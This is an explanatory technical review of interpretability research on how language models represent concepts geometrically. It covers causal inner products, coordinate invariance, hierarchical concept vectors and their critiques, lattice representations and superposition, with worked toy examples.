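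Park and colleagues computed the whitened inner product for every pair among their 27 LLaMA-2 concepts and displayed the absolute values as a heatmap. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, but the ten verb-form concepts overlapped with one another, as did the four language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish. The researchers suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns and English only proper ones.

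The ordinary dot product did better than expected. Most causally separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under it too, perhaps because the initial weights or the training procedure favour unembedding vectors that spread evenly in all directions. Whitening still helped in two cases. The direction from common to rare synonyms had a large ordinary dot product with many unrelated concepts, and whitening made these much smaller. English→French had a small ordinary dot product with the other language pairs. After whitening, it overlapped with French→German and French→Spanish, which share a language with it, and stayed nearly orthogonal to German→Spanish, which does not.

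The two dot products differed much more in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. The ordinary one showed no sensible pattern, while the whitened one showed roughly the same structure as in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them, which may give the origin a meaning. A method that used ordinary cosines would therefore have appeared sound on LLaMA-2 but failed on Gemma-2B.

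The near-zero entries are weaker evidence than the blocks, because high dimension and whitening can make unrelated directions nearly orthogonal. The plots used to check Assumption 3.3 add little to the heatmap. They show the readings of two steering vectors on all 32,000 tokens, with no correlation for gender and English→French but a clear one for two verb concepts. When M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance of two such readings equals the whitened inner product of the two concepts, so the plots and the heatmap display the same numbers.

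### Distances that depend on the context

A causal inner product applies the same rule everywhere in the space. In their later work on steering, Park, Nief and colleagues argue that no such flat geometry is sufficient. They reason that two context embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a short step Δ away from λ, it is approximately

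½ Δ·Cov[γ | λ]Δ,

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its probability at λ.

In the first toy model, with the words "king", "queen" and "bread", "king" and "queen" each have a probability of 49 percent at the context embedding (1, 0). At (1, 3), "queen" has a probability of 99.5 percent. By this measure, the same short step along the gender direction changes the prediction about 80 times as much at (1, 0) as at (1, 3).

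At λ = 0 all tokens are equally probable, and Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance used for whitening. The causal inner product is therefore the special case of a uniform next-token distribution, which is rare in ordinary text. Dual steering replaces this fixed covariance with the covariance at the current context and updates it after every small step.

Even the midpoint between two contexts depends on the geometry. The straight line from (1, 1) to (1, −1) passes through (1, 0), where "bread" has a probability of 2.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent at either end. Averaging the expected unembedding vectors instead keeps "bread" at 1.6 percent. Park, Nief and colleagues found the same contrast in CLIP, a type of model that matches images to text. Halfway along the straight line between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model gave more probability to pictures of black-and-white dogs. Halfway along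 the other path, it divided its probability between black dogs and white dogs. For a feature that runs along a curve, distance could also be measured along the curve.

### Which changes are only changes of description

Yao and colleagues turn these ambiguities into a rule for stating results. They consider a claim about a representation incomplete until the researcher specifies which transformations only change how the representation is described. A property that changes under one of these transformations belongs to the description rather than the representation. The researcher must also state what kind of object the claim concerns, how the analysis produces it, and what property it is supposed to have.

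The permitted transformations form a group. Yao and colleagues compare three nested groups.

| Group | Permitted changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | any invertible linear map, and a shift | parallel differences, the dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections |
| Similarity | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and a shift | the above, and angles between differences and the ranking of nearest neighbours |
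| Isometry | rotation, reflection, and a shift | the above, and lengths, distances and the strength of a steering vector |

A larger group of transformations leaves fewer quantities unchanged, but a claim about a quantity it does leave unchanged is stronger. Versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ partly in their choice of group. None of the usual versions requires an inner product, not even the one that treats activations as sums of feature directions. The evidence for them often does, because researchers report cosines, principal components and steering strengths. Yao and colleagues find a shift between two geometric objects in a well-known study by Andy Arditi and coauthors of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi and coauthors added a vector to activations, so its length mattered. In a separate test, they scaled the same vector to length one and removed its direction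 from activations. Both interventions worked, but the first concerns a displacement and the second a line.

A steering vector belongs to the activation space V, while a probe belongs to the dual space V* of linear functions on V, so the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule converts probes into nonzero steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, the probe that returns the first coordinate is unchanged by every map sending (v₁, v₂) to (v₁, cv₁ + ev₂) with e ≠ 0. A consistent rule would have to assign it a steering vector that these maps also leave unchanged, but only (0, 0) stays fixed for every c and e. A causal inner product avoids this obstacle because it also uses the covariance of the vocabulary, which changes along with the coordinates.

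The network's design limits the choice of group, and the limit depends on where a researcher reads the vectors. When a language model moves information between positions in a text, it computes a query vector and a key vector at each position, and these affect the result only through the dot products of queries with keys. One can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's behaviour. The cosine similarity between two keys is therefore not a property of the function that the model computes. KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarities, could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. A common way of encoding word order allows only rotations and rescalings of pairs of coordinates, but these can still change cosines. Yao and colleagues propose comparing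 two keys by the average squared difference between their dot products with a query, which is the same in all these coordinate systems.

This freedom does not affect the running total that passes from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. Many language models also divide an activation by its length, or by something close to it, before a layer processes it, so the computation depends on the ordinary dot product. The case against raw cosines is therefore strongest at the last layer and within the query and key vectors.

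One objection is that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the angles remain stable when the network is retrained from different random starting points. They find that researchers rarely do so. A second objection is that their framework only relabels familiar assumptions. They answer that it makes disputes more precise, because researchers who disagree about whether two concepts are orthogonal can ask which inner product makes them so, and why.

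### What models with identical outputs have in common

An invertible change of coordinates preserves every probability. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) studies the converse question of how far two models can differ if they assign the same probability to every next token in every context. Geoffrey Roeder and coauthors had answered it in 2021 for models of equal dimension d that satisfy a diversity condition, which requires both the context embeddings and the differences between unembedding vectors to span all d dimensions. Under this condition, an invertible matrix relates the context embeddings of the two models, and its inverse transpose relates their unembedding differences. The changes of coordinates that Park and colleagues describe are therefore the only ones possible for such models.

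*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives the proof, which is mostly linear algebra. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so the dot product of a context embedding with the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors is the same in both models. With d linearly independent differences, d linear equations express one model's context embedding in terms of the other's, through the same matrix for every context. Repeating the argument with d contexts whose embeddings are linearly independent shows that the matrix is invertible and gives the rule for the unembedding vectors.

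Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimension. Suppose a model has three dimensions, but the differences between its unembedding vectors all lie in a plane. The part of a context embedding perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect the output probabilities, so an equivalent model could distort it in any way, linear or not. Their Theorem 5 shows that two models have the same output distribution exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their vectors that affect the outputs. The distribution alone determines how many dimensions those parts have.

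The all-or-none result, Theorem 14, concerns questions appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if, in the directions relevant to the answers, its context embedding after the text and the question is an affine function of its embedding after the text alone. A linear probe applied to the text alone can then recover the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if asked. If one model has this property, and the directions involved lie within the parts that affect the outputs, every model with the same distribution has it too. The requirement on the directions always holds under the diversity condition.

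In the part of the space that affects the outputs, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when one pair's log-odds are a fixed multiple of the other's in every context. This condition depends only on the output probabilities, so equivalent models must have the same parallel differences. The probabilities do not determine angles in general, so equivalent models can still differ in which concepts are orthogonal.

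The theorem applies to models with the same vocabulary and identical outputs, and does not establish that any model has linear properties. Marconato and colleagues point out that real models may lack the capacity to match the distribution of human text. They also note that plots of principal components regularly show parallel structure that the theorem does not guarantee. Large distortions in the directions that affect no output would hide this structure, so something else about training or network design probably keeps those distortions small.

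Nearly identical outputs give a much weaker guarantee. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models in which each context embedding lies close to the vector of its most probable label. The two models in a pair have the same labels but arrange them differently. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers and the divergence between their outputs goes to zero, but the arrangements stay as different as before. Raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which would be 1 if a linear map related the two sets of context embeddings, never exceeded 0.001.

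Trained networks with nearly equal test loss can also arrange the same classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier twice, with only two dimensions in its last layer. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two runs' representations was only 0.55. Two dimensions leave little room to arrange the classes, and wider networks learned more similar representations in experiments on artificial data. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that representations must be similar if the models agree closely enough on log-probabilities, including those of very unlikely labels. That condition is hard for language models to meet, because they often assign non-negligible probability to only a few next tokens. No comparable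 theory exists for the middle layers.

### What a reported cosine similarity can support

If two difference vectors at the last layer have a cosine of exactly 1, they are parallel, and they stay parallel under any invertible linear change of coordinates. A cosine merely near 1 can change greatly under such a map. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but dividing the first coordinate by ten makes them orthogonal. Cosines this high are common when all the vectors share one large component, so a cosine of 0.9 means little without the typical value for unrelated pairs in the same layer.

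A whitened cosine at the last layer has a more definite meaning because it predicts the side effects of steering. Adding c Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to a context embedding changes the log-odds of another concept Z in proportion to the whitened inner product of W and Z. If two concepts are orthogonal in this sense, steering one should leave the odds of the other unchanged, and researchers can test this. Adding the raw probe direction γ_W instead changes the log-odds of Z in proportion to the ordinary dot product. In the toy model, where the two directions were 45 degrees apart, this side effect made the output French half the time.

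Without such a test, an ordinary cosine describes only one network in one set of coordinates. It can still support comparisons within that network, such as which of two pairs of directions is closer, if the ranking stays the same after whitening and retraining. But a cosine alone cannot show that two concepts are independent in the model. Comparing a cosine of 0.2 in LLaMA-2 with one of 0.4 in Gemma-2B also makes little sense, because the ordinary dot product behaved so differently in the two models.

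A measure for comparing networks should not depend on either network's coordinates, but it becomes uninformative if it ignores too many kinds of transformation. Yao and colleagues cite a result of Simon Kornblith and coauthors that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map generally cannot tell two networks apart if their layers have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 sentences, every pair of networks would appear to match.

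At a middle layer, the covariance of the activations can replace the covariance of the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a direction that works like a probe, and compares two words by the covariance of their probe readings over 114,688 positions in web text. Apart from a centring step, the resulting cosine is the correlation between the two readings. It is unchanged by any invertible change of coordinates, though it could vary with the collection of texts used.

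## How categories and hierarchies are arranged

The concept male→female can be defined by the difference between paired words such as "king" and "queen". Being an animal has no such pairs, because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. Hierarchies also fall outside causal separability, which covers concepts that combine freely, because no word names a mammal that isn't an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to both cases. In this account, animal is a vector with a definite length, the category {mammal, bird, fish} is a polytope, and the animal vector is perpendicular to the differences between the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. Like the definitions they build on, these results apply only to the last layer.

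### Concepts defined by sets of words

Each attribute w has a set Y(w) of tokens. For example, Y(mammal) contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A binary feature indicates whether the output has an attribute, such as being an animal. A binary contrast, such as mammal→bird, distinguishes one attribute from another.

An attribute z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w), as mammal is to animal. A contrast is subordinate to another concept if both of its values fall under a single value of that concept. For example, dog→cat is subordinate to the feature mammal, and parrot→eagle is subordinate to the category {mammal, bird, fish}. Dog→eagle is not subordinate to bird→mammal, because dog falls under mammal and eagle falls under bird.

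The older definition required that a steering vector not affect causally separable concepts. Definition 3 extends this requirement to subordinate concepts. For example, adding the animal vector to a context embedding should make animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds, because a vector that also favoured mammals would mix two concepts.

### How a direction acquires a length

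Write g(y) for the unembedding vector of token y after whitening, which puts probes and steering vectors into one space with the ordinary dot product. Let u be a unit vector that represents the feature animal. Adding u to a context embedding changes the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ by u·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Definition 3 constrains this number in two ways:

1. "Dog" and "eagle" are both animals, so the contrast between them is subordinate to the feature, and the change must be zero. The same holds for "oak" and "bread", since neither is an animal.
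2. "Dog" is an animal and "bread" is not, so the change must be positive.

The reading u·g(y) therefore has one value for all animal words and a lower value for all other words. The change of origin in Theorem 4 makes the lower value 0 and the higher value b, without changing any probability. Under Definition 5, the animal vector is then ℓ = bu, which has length b, so ℓ·g(y) is b² = ‖ℓ‖² for every animal word and 0 for every other word.

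The theorem implies that "cat" and "dog" have exactly the same reading for "animal". Park and colleagues expect training to produce this only approximately, with readings scattered around b for animals and around 0 for other words, and a spread that is small compared with b.

A toy model with five dimensions satisfies the theorem exactly. The concept vectors are

animal = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
mammal = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
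bird = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
plant = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)
dog = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1)

and the table gives the dot product of each with six tokens.

| Token | g(y) | animal | mammal | bird | plant | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1, −1, 0, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
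| oak | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bread | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column contains only zeros and the squared length of its concept vector. "Bread" has none of the five attributes, so it lies at the origin. Adding the animal vector to a context embedding raises the score of each of the four animal words by 1, so the odds among them don't change.

### Which vectors are perpendicular

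Theorem 8 assumes that all the features involved have vector representations. It then states four orthogonality relations.

| Part | Perpendicular vectors | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | animal, and mammal − animal | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (b) | animal, and bird − mammal | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0, 0) |
| (c) | animal − plant, and bird − mammal | (1, 0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 1, 0, 0) |
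| (d) | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

The proof of part (a) starts from the effect of adding the vector mammal − animal to a context embedding. In the toy model, this raises the scores of "dog" and "cat" by 1, lowers those of "eagle" and "trout" by 1, and doesn't change those of "oak" and "bread". The vector therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. That contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding the animal vector must not change it. This makes mammal − animal orthogonal to the animal vector under a causal inner product.

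Part (a) also holds for birds, and subtracting the statement for mammals from the one for birds gives (b). For (c), neither birds nor mammals are plants, so the plant vector must not affect the contrast between them either. Part (d) follows from Pythagoras' theorem. By (a), the squared length of mammal − animal is 2 − 1 = 1, that of dog − mammal is 3 − 2 = 1, and that of dog − animal is 3 − 1 = 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the first two vectors meet at a right angle.

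Parent and child vectors overlap, so they are not perpendicular. In the toy model, animal and mammal are 45 degrees apart because the mammal vector contains the whole animal vector. The bird vector contains it too, and is 60 degrees from the mammal vector. This overlap could cause trouble for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into many separate feature directions. Park and colleagues suggest describing the space with the vectors animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal instead, which separate the general concept from what each kind adds to it.

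The result depends on the vectors' lengths, so we could not state it in a theory that treats concepts only as directions. If we scale the animal and mammal vectors to length one, the dot product in part (a) becomes 0.71 − 1 = −0.29.

In the toy model, the squared distance between two concepts equals the number of steps between them in the tree, so it is 2 from mammal to bird, by way of animal, and 3 from dog to bird. Theorem 8 makes squared distances add up along any line of descent, but it does not require the squared distance between siblings to equal the number of steps. Earlier work often placed hierarchies in hyperbolic space, which can hold a branching tree in as few as two dimensions. Flat space can also hold a tree, but it needs roughly one dimension for each concept. Park and colleagues found no link to hyperbolic geometry in language models.

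### Polytopes and simplices

Definition 7 represents a category by the convex hull of its members' vectors, the smallest convex set containing them. Two members give a line segment, and three give a triangle unless they lie on a line. By part (b), the polytope for kinds of animal is perpendicular to the animal vector, and the kinds of mammal form another polytope perpendicular to both. Park and colleagues describe the full hierarchy as a direct sum of such pieces.

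The definition allows absurd categories, such as {dog, sandwich, running}. In one sense the paper proposes, for a category to be natural, the model must be able to give its members any combination of probabilities. Proposition 9 shows that if such a category has k mutually exclusive members, their vectors form a simplex with k vertices. If the vectors of three members lay on a line, moving along it could not change the probability of one member without also changing the odds between the other two. If they form a triangle, moving towards a vertex at right angles to the opposite side changes that member's probability and keeps the odds between the other two the same. Induction extends the argument to larger k.

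The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show how the condition can fail. Four points need three dimensions to form a simplex, but these words formed a parallelogram in the earlier toy model, spanning only two dimensions because they combine two concepts. The odds of "queen" against "king" in that model always equal the odds of "reine" against "roi", so no context embedding can make "king" and "reine" likely and the other two words unlikely.

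### The WordNet experiments

The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and places these groups under broader ones. They counted a word as an animal word, for example, if it belonged to any group below animal, and they added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 groups of nouns and 364 of verbs.

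They estimated a vector for each group with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding a direction along which groups lie far apart while the members of each group lie close together. The variant multiplies the group's average vector by the inverse of its covariance matrix, which favours directions in which the members vary little. It then sets the vector's length to the members' average reading along that direction. Because 50 words are far too few to determine a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows, the researchers used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. They note that the resulting vector is similar to the plain average of the group's words.

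The researchers first tested whether such vectors exist. For each group, they fitted a vector to 70 percent of the words and projected the other 30 percent onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most groups, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which made every group arbitrary. The held-out members then averaged close to 0. This is good evidence that the words in a WordNet group share a component that other words lack.

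The researchers also calculated how much the log-odds between two words change when a parent contrast, scaled to length one, is added to a context embedding. This change is the same in every context, so calculating it requires no text. The table gives its mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words.

| Vector added | Change for pairs in the same contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change for pairs in the subordinate contrast |
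|---|---|---|---|
| plant→animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal→reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid→solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal→food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist→contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete→player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, adding plant→animal multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170 and barely changes the odds between reptiles and mammals. But under the theory, the odds should not change for any individual reptile–mammal pair, and a change of one standard deviation, 1.22 in log-odds, multiplies or divides them by 3.4. The experiment also used vectors fitted to all the words rather than to 70 percent of them. Because the method picks a direction along which animal words vary little, it partly ensures that mammals and reptiles in the fitting data get similar readings. A test on held-out words would be more convincing.

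Another comparison was between the cosine similarities of the concept vectors and the distances between groups in WordNet. Siblings such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, as expected if both contain the animal vector. In the shuffled data, parent and child vectors were still similar, because the parent's words included the child's, but sibling vectors were nearly orthogonal. The similarity between siblings therefore comes from the meanings of the words, not from how the groups overlap.

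The test of part (a) measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference child − parent. The cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Two online posts from 2024 argue that almost any categories would show this orthogonality. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* ran the original code on new lists of words written by ChatGPT. Six lists named emotions, including joy, sadness, anger and fear. Another five were deliberately meaningless, and one began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine".

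The emotion words produced the same kind of plot as the animals. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to lie on opposite sides of zero. The nonsense categories also produced this kind of plot, and they formed simplices as the kinds of animal had. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a longer version of the argument, replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and still found the orthogonality and the polytopes.

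The longer post explains this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of at least six dimensions. Whitening makes their vectors orthonormal, whatever they were before. Now invent a class, the "bleggs", consisting of a, b and c. Its vector is the average of its members:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
a − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

blegg·(a − blegg) = 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

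The product is exactly zero, as part (a) states for a parent and its child. The class also satisfies Theorem 4, since blegg's dot product is 1/3, its own squared length, with each member and 0 with the other three tokens. Part (b) holds because blegg·(b − a) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Part (c) holds when the other class consists of d, e and f. These results don't depend on what the tokens mean or how a model uses them.

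Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their vectors orthogonal. The longer post argues that they will still be nearly orthogonal, because random directions in a high-dimensional space almost always are. If one unit vector lies along the first axis and another is drawn at random, their dot product is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has expected value 1/d. The dot product also has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d.

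| Dimensions | Typical size of the cosine, 1/√d | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 55° |
| 100 | 0.100 | 84° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 88.7° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 89.1° |

A cosine of 0.02 in Gemma-2B is therefore no evidence that the model represents two concepts separately. For the same reason, the near-zero entries for LLaMA-2's 27 concepts were weak evidence.

Simplices are even easier to obtain. Three random points lie on a line with probability zero, and in general, up to d + 1 random points in d dimensions form a simplex. In 2,048 dimensions, 2,049 randomly chosen words should therefore form one. The longer post adds that a further random point will almost never fall inside the polytope.

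Some parts of the objection are weaker than others. Theorem 4 predicts a sadness reading of zero for every word that isn't about sadness, whether it is "bliss" or "toaster", so joy is not a problem for the theory. To steer between the two emotions, one would use the contrast vector sadness − joy, which has readings of opposite sign for the two sets of words. The posts overlook this vector when they conclude that a transformation under which opposites look orthogonal makes it impossible to steer both ways. The emotion lists also overlap, with "displeasure" and "disdain" under both anger and disgust.

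The nonsense categories are not random samples of the vocabulary. "Toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" are all nouns for things one could photograph, unlike most of Gemma's 256,000 tokens, so their vectors may well share a component. The untrained vectors are a cleaner control because they contain no meaning.

A reader's comment on the longer post points out that the words for mammals help determine both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they would appear in the upper right corner of the plots whatever they meant. Park and colleagues did fit the vectors in their animal plots to all the words, holding none out. The nonsense plots therefore show that readers cannot use this kind of plot to tell a real category from an invented one.

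### What the controls can distinguish

Neither post repeats the experiment with held-out words, a test that an invented class of random vectors would fail. In the six-token example, a vector fitted to a and b has a dot product of zero with the held-out member c. Averaging can always produce a vector that fits the words it was computed from, but that vector can't be used to predict anything about new members unless the members of the class have something in common.

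This settles whether the WordNet groups have concept vectors, but not whether orthogonality is informative. Park and colleagues ran separate controls for the second question. The shorter post describes the first version of their paper. The longer post does not discuss the controls, although it refers to the orthogonality result as Theorem 8, its number in the revised version, which already contained them.

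In one control, Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a group chosen at random. The cosine moved far from zero, which they take as a sign that high dimension alone does not explain the orthogonality. But unrelated vectors would give the same result. If p and c are orthogonal and have length one, then p·(c − p) = −1, and the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71. The control shows that subtracting an arbitrary vector does not produce orthogonality, but not that the true parent is special, because any larger set that contains the child's words might work as well.

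The shuffled vectors test that possibility, and their cosines were near zero. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and derive it in an appendix, using {dog, sandwich, running} as the child of a larger set that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The calculation is the same as for the bleggs. When the vectors are averages, the orthogonality follows from the child's words being a subset of the parent's.

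In their last control, they drew a separate random 70 percent of each group's words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, a magnitude about nine times that typical of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. They conclude that the orthogonality does reflect meaning.

The value of −0.2 can be explained by sampling the parent's and child's words separately. If the parent has N words with orthonormal vectors and each concept vector is the average of all its words, the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both 1/N, so parent·(child − parent) is zero. If each average instead uses a 70 percent sample, drawn separately for parent and child, the dot product is still 1/N on average, but the parent's squared length rises to 1/(0.7N) because it averages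 fewer words. The product parent·(child − parent) is then about −0.43/N. The cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

The real vectors avoid this penalty because animal words have a large component in common, so leaving out 30 percent of them hardly changes their average. The control therefore concerns orthogonality, but the real and shuffled data again differ mainly in this shared component, which was already evident from the held-out words.

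Another reason to expect values near zero is that, if the children divide up the parent's words, the parent's average is a weighted average of the children's averages. The products parent·(child − parent), with the same weights, must therefore add up to zero for any categories. Individual products can still be far from zero. For example, if the two equal halves of a class have averages (3, 0) and (0, 1), the class average is (1.5, 0.5) and the two products are 2 and −2.

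In Gemma, the cosines were close to zero for individual groups as well as on average. This supports the more specific claim behind Theorem 4, that one kind of animal is about as much an animal as another. It is unclear how strong this support is, because the estimation method searches for directions with that property. A fairer comparison would use invented parent categories, such as a mixture of birds and vehicles, whose words share a component as strong as the one animal words share, and would measure everything on held-out words.

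The critics are therefore right that orthogonality and simplices are close to automatic in this setting and cannot by themselves show that a model has organized its concepts into a hierarchy. They have not refuted Theorem 8, which concerns what follows if the vectors exist. The best evidence that something like these vectors exists comes from the results on held-out words and the similarity between siblings, both of which disappeared under shuffling. Both results also fit the simpler description that words with related meanings have similar vectors.

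### Lattices in place of trees

WordNet is not quite a tree, because some groups have more than one parent. A dog, for example, is both a canine and a domestic animal, and neither of those groups contains the other. When a group had several parents, Park and colleagues used only one.

The lattice representation hypothesis, proposed in 2026, allows categories to overlap. It combines linear representations with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that derives hierarchies from tables of objects and their attributes. Each attribute has a direction v and a threshold t, and a vector h has the attribute if v·h ≥ t, so the vectors with that attribute form a half-space. A concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces, and one concept falls under another if its region lies inside the other's.

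Take four animals and three attributes:

| | Mammal | Bird | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | no | yes |
| wolf | yes | no | no |
| hen | no | yes | yes |
| eagle | no | yes | no |

The concept domestic mammal has two parents, mammal and domestic animal, and its region is the overlap of their half-spaces. This operation is called the meet. The join of two concepts is the most specific concept that covers both. The join of domestic mammal and domestic bird is domestic animal, because domestic is the only listed attribute they share. A set in which every two elements have a meet and a join is a lattice.

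Unlike angles, the inclusions between these regions do not depend on the choice of inner product. But the nonsense objection applies here too, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can divide d + 1 points in general position in every possible way. Gemma-2B represents words in 2,048 dimensions, so if 2,049 words with vectors in general position were randomly assigned to two groups, some half-space would still contain exactly the words in one group. A half-space is evidence for a concept only if it also correctly sorts words that were not used to fit it.

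## How many features fit into one activation space

The exact right angles in the theorems on hierarchies take up roughly one dimension per concept. A model with 4,096 dimensions would then have room for only about 4,096 concepts, far fewer than a language model appears to distinguish. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, which means that a probe for one feature also responds to others. How many features fit depends on how much interference is tolerable, how many features are active in the same text, and how the network reads them.

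### Two features in one dimension

Studies of word vectors had already raised the possibility that a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) recounts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it to a shorter list h = Wx, and approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared error, giving more weight to more important features.

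One of these networks had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 percent, it stored all five as vectors pointing to the vertices of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

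*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a case with two features and one dimension. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are active, in which case h = 0 and both outputs are 0. With p = 0.05, that happens in 0.25 percent of cases, so the expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of p = 0.05, ten times as much.

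With the ReLU, the reading explains 95 percent of each feature's variance, and this figure approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. The best linear reading explains 50 percent, however rare the features are.

Superposition was first proposed to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons can also occur without it. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still orthogonal. Shi and colleagues therefore count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover them to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear what would generalize to real networks.

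### Storing a feature and reading it out

Elhage and colleagues treated easy readout as a benefit that comes with linear storage. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i, aᵢ is its vector, and A is the matrix with these vectors as columns. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe bᵢ such that bᵢ·h differs from zᵢ by less than a tolerance ε.

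Suppose the feature vectors are cat = (1, 0) and happy = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.6, so reading each feature with its own vector would mix them up. The probes (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy avoid this. A text with the value 0.5 for cat and 1 for happy has the activation (1.1, 0.8). The cat probe returns 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the happy probe returns 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Exact readings require each probe to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector, which is possible even when the feature vectors aren't perpendicular to each other.

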